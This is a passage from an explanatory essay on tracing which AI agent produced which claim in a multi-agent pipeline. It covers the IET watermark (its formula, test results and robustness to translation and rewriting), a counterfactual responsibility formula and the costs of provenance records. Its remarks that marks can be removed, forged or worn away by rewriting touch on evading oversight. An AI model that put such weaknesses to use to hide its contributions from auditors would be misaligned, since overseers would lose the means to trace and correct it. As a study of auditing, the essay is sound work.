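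Intact identifiers give both checkers an exact list of candidate pages, but matching a page to a claim is still guesswork. Like citations added after a model has finished writing, the results can show that a page supports a claim, but not that A relied on it.

*Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) describes a better record than a page's name, one that ties each claim to a passage, the version of the source and the steps that came before the claim. The version matters because the forum poster could edit or delete the post after A read it. With the saved version, an investigator could at least rerun A on the same text.

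### Marks in the wording

Labels and identifiers disappear when someone pastes the text into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, put the record into the wording itself with a method called Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), a form of watermarking. Each agent has a secret key, and its software uses the key to adjust the score of every possible next token slightly before the model picks one:

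adjusted score = original score + κ × (value that the key gives the token)

The constant κ sets the strength of the mark. The values depend on the key and the preceding token, so an agent doesn't keep favouring the same words. An auditor who has everyone's keys can later look up the value each key would have given each token. Averaging these values over a window of w tokens gives a score for agent a at position t:

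f(t, a) = (1/w) × [value of token t + … + value of token t + w − 1]

Suppose, for simplicity, that each key gives half the vocabulary a value of +1 and the other half −1. If the mark makes A choose favoured tokens 60% of the time, the average under A's key is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Under any other key, about half the tokens are favoured by chance, so the average is close to zero. In a window of 64 tokens, chance typically moves the average by about 0.12, enough to cause mistakes. A window of 256 tokens halves this variation but is more likely to mix text from two agents. In the researchers' tests, a 64-token window worked best.

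The auditor measures the gap between the highest and second-highest scores at each position. It splits the text where that gap shifts and assigns each segment to the agent with the best score. Nian and colleagues tested this with groups of four, five and six agents, all based on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the range of results over nine arrangements. Overlap for each agent is the number of tokens correctly assigned to it, divided by the number of tokens that it wrote, that the auditor assigned to it, or both. The reported overlap is the average over agents.

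| Method | Overlap | Tokens assigned to the right agent |
|---|---|---|
| IET | 0.81–0.84 | 82–87% |
| Two existing watermarks, adapted to this task | 0.61–0.73 | 74–84% |
| Statistical model of each agent's style | 0.58–0.64 | 73–77% |
| Splitting the text by layout or vocabulary | 0.25–0.56 | 35–71% |
| Asking a language model | 0.11–0.19 | 19–32% |

IET beat the better existing watermark by 8 to 19 points in overlap, but by only 2 to 7 points in the share of tokens. IET didn't measurably reduce accuracy on arithmetic or school mathematics problems, though the test used 100 problems of each kind and could have missed a small loss.

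Replacing names, email addresses and other personal details with placeholders barely changed either score, apart from small drops in two of the six-agent arrangements. Translating the text into another language and back lowered token accuracy by 2.4% for French and 5.3% for Chinese. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6%. The auditor already knew where each agent's text began and ended in these rewriting tests, so the losses could be larger in practice, and heavier rewriting gradually destroys the mark.

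IET identifies which model chose the words, but the idea may have come from elsewhere. If A repeats the forum post's allegation in its own words, the sentence carries A's mark and nothing that identifies the post. If B then rewrites that sentence, B's word choices replace A's. An auditor who receives only C's recommendation would learn only that C wrote it. The method would be more useful if the company pasted the summary, rating and recommendation into one report, because the auditor could then tell which model wrote each part.

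The method also requires honest agents. Nian and colleagues assume that every agent applies its own key and that a trusted auditor holds all the keys. They don't test what happens when someone removes or forges a mark. Since the method changes token scores, whoever runs the model has to install it, so a company that buys access to a closed model can't add IET by itself.

### Should provenance be mandatory?

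Hu, Huang and colleagues argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (May 2026) that no one can assign responsibility fairly without records made throughout an agent's work. They start from harms that no single component causes. Several add-ons may each pass a safety review but break a regulation when an agent combines them, and each developer can then point to its own clean review. They also expect companies to do too little voluntarily, because a company that tests how its product combines with others bears the full cost while everyone shares the benefit.

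They want records that make it possible to measure each party's contribution, trace it through the run, and intervene before harm occurs. They define a party's contribution as

κ = p(harm | what happened) − p(harm | the same run without the party's decisions)

This κ is unrelated to watermark strength. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to its κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining share falls on institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap.

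The formula describes another counterfactual effect, so a record alone isn't enough to calculate it. Hu and colleagues call it a "theoretical anchor" and suggest approximating it from logs, replays and controlled removals. Their experiments show that software can often predict from an agent's early steps that a run will fail. This could help someone stop the run in time, but it doesn't measure how much one company contributed to the failure.

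The formula also has the usual problem with duplicates. If agents from two companies give C the same false claim about debts, κ is zero for both and the formula assigns all responsibility to institutions, whereas a Shapley value would divide it between the companies. Even when κ is positive, the definition fixes only the ratio between the parties' shares, not the institutions' share.

The case for keeping records doesn't depend on this formula. A complete list of what each model read, with the exact versions, would solve the problem of the forgotten email in A's context and give investigators the material to rerun the chain. In response to concerns about overhead, Hu and colleagues argue that distrust holds agents back more. They point to self-driving cars, which they say spread faster in cities that put safety and transparency first. That comparison supports the value of trust, but it doesn't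 show that detailed provenance would create trust or that small companies could afford to keep such records.

A full record poses a serious privacy risk because it contains whatever the models read, including customers' messages and confidential files. Nian and colleagues note that companies often redact or withhold logs for this reason. IET avoids sharing logs, since the auditor needs only the keys and the final text, but this means it can't name the web page. Labels carry a similar risk, because even a list of names may reveal whom a company has been investigating.

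Companies must also cooperate for a record to pass between them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which each system signs its contribution before passing a task on. The signatures make it hard for a company to deny its part later, but they cannot always be enforced across different systems. If the ratings agency that runs B sends only "high risk", C receives no record of the three pages, even if A's operator labelled them carefully.

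The same paper explains that provenance records become large and slow to search when a system makes dozens of model calls and retrieves thousands of documents. PROV, an established web standard, stores these records as a graph with links such as "used" and "was derived from", and an agent may have to wait for a search of that graph before it can act. Developers could keep full records for risky actions and summaries for the rest, but they would have to decide in advance which actions are risky, and a routine web search may have brought in the forum post.
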